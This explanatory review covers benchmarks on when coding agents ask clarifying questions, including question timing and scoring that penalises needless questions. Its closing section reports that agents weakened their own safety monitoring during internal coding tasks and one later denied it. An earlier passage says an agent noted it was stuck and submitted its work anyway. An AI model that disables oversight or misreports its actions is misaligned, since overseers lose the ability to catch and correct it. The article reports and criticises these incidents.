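*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on larger jobs. It adapted 100 jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. The agent receives an incomplete request, inspects the files and questions a simulated client without a limit. It then builds the software without further help. A job counts as a success only if the software passes every test.

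Of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra completed the most jobs, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63%. The lowest completed 39%. Li and colleagues also varied what two of the cheaper models could find out.

| | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions at any time | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| **GLM-5.3 Flash** | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

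Asking before coding closed more than half of the performance gap between agents that knew only the initial request and agents that knew everything. But on average, the agents got the client to fully state only a third to a half of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They could work out some of the others from the files. Their instructions were to clarify important details such as the software's inputs and outputs, so the benchmark tests how well agents ask more than whether they would think to ask without being told.

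*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) tests whether agents decide to ask. It puts three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one database request concerns "countries in the Middle East", a phrase that covers different countries for different users. The agent can use a tool to ask a simulated person, who answers only questions about one of the gaps. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

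| | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent may ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The scores are so low partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time. But on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 only 23%. In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

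### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati and colleagues studied timing by giving agents missing information at fixed points in a task. They first ran each task three times with complete instructions and recorded the average number of actions. They then removed a piece of information, restarted the agent and inserted a user message supplying it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment measures how useful an answer is at each point, not whether an agent would have asked for it.

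The researchers scored the results with pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. This measure is generous, since an agent with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a pass@3 of 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. The table covers two of the three benchmarks and two of the four kinds of information they studied. The goal is what the user wants the agent to produce, and the input is the data the agent should use.

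| | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal, MCP-Atlas** | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| **Input, MCP-Atlas** | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| **Goal, SWE-Bench Pro** | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| **Input, SWE-Bench Pro** | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the task, with pass@3 falling from 0.78 to the baseline. They also conclude that clarifying the input keeps its value until about 50%, and that asking for any clarification past the midpoint leads to worse results than never asking.

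Their figures support a more modest claim. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, agents that had the goal clarified at 30% still scored 0.50, compared with 0.40 for agents that were never told. The difference between goals and inputs is also less clear than the claim suggests, because by 30% both had lost about three quarters of the benefit they brought at 10%. Late information about the input did worse than none on MCP-Atlas, but only by about two cases in 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, all four kinds of information were better than none when they arrived at 70% or 90%.

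Asking earlier is still usually better, and sometimes much better. Tasks in MCP-Atlas take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through is after the first or second action. An unstated convention probably counts as missing background knowledge, which the researchers call "context", and they had too few tasks of that kind to say much about when to ask.

An agent can also ask too early. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in HiL-Bench's database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the written request alone. Nobody reading "show sales by quarter" would know that a database stores both fiscal and calendar quarters. In SWE-Clar, agents could inspect the files before asking, and they did better when they finished their questions before writing code. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that ask while coding may confuse abandoned assumptions with current requirements.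 Results from the two benchmarks suggest that agents should explore first, then ask, then build. Real clients and freelancers also seem to settle most details early. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the original Upwork request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

### Asking too much

A benchmark that gives credit only for finding gaps rewards an agent for asking about everything. HiL-Bench avoids this with a score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it resolves:

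Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which are relevant and resolve four of the gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is under 15%. If it had asked five questions, four of them relevant, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, penalise slow questioning instead. They average the turn numbers in which an agent obtains each missing detail, so an agent that obtains three details in turns 1, 1 and 4 scores 2. Lower scores are better. The average leaves out details the agent never obtains, so an agent could improve its score by giving up early. A second measure therefore counts the details the agent obtains.

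Trinh and colleagues also used penalties in training. Their reward gives 0.3 for a question about a real gap, takes away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question, and adds the share of gaps found by the end. In a task with four gaps, finding one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. A question with probability p of hitting a new gap is worth asking when:

0.55 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 15%, so the reward allows five or six misses for every hit. A developer who wanted fewer questions could raise the penalty. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B with this reward, and on new tasks it found more gaps and asked a larger share of relevant questions. A version trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, which suggests it had learned something general about when to ask.

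These measures treat all needless questions as equally bad and all gaps as equally serious. An agent that needlessly checks the dose of a drug loses as much as one that needlessly checks the colour of a button. That is reasonable for comparing models on similar tasks, but it is a poor guide to how often a model should ask in a hospital.

A high rate of asking doesn't by itself show that a model asks too much. In a separate test by Gulati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, even though every task was missing information. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than Claude, in 3% of sessions compared with 11%, but differences in ability could explain that as easily as differences in their questions.

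### When nobody can answer

An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask, and even a user who is present may not know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent to add a module that retries the payment, but the shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so retrying them would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't seen the records, so asking would not help, and the agent has to check them itself.

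Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 52% of the useful requirements users added later could have been inferred from the project. They then built 64 tasks in which the user doesn't know everything the work requires but the project contains evidence of the rest. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the user's partial instruction than with full requirements. Telling models to treat the instruction as evidence about what the task requires, instead of following it literally, raised their scores by 16 to 34 points but left a large gap. Often the agents had never opened the record that mattered, or had seen the evidence and not used it.

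Date order is a good candidate for this kind of search, since one date such as 13/05 from the same writer would settle it. If the agent finds only one ambiguous invoice, it can still do the work that doesn't depend on the date, such as checking the amount and drafting the payment, and leave a note asking whether 04/05 means 4 May or 5 April. It shouldn't send the money on a guess if the payment can't be reversed.

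An agent can learn what a task requires from evidence in a project, but that evidence alone shouldn't give it new permissions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring. One agent later denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The incidents happened during internal coding tasks, and Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, points out that the cause is still unknown. The agents may have misread their instructions, or they may have understood them and gone ahead anyway. If they understood, training them to ask about meaning would not be enough.

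A chatbot that read the instruction the same way could only have suggested switching off the monitoring, and a person could have said no. The agents had enough access to make the change themselves, and weaker monitoring makes later mistakes harder to catch. When only one of the possible readings of an instruction would allow an agent to weaken a safeguard, the agent should assume it doesn't have permission until someone with the authority to grant it does. If nobody is available, it should leave the safeguard alone and report that part of the task as unfinished.
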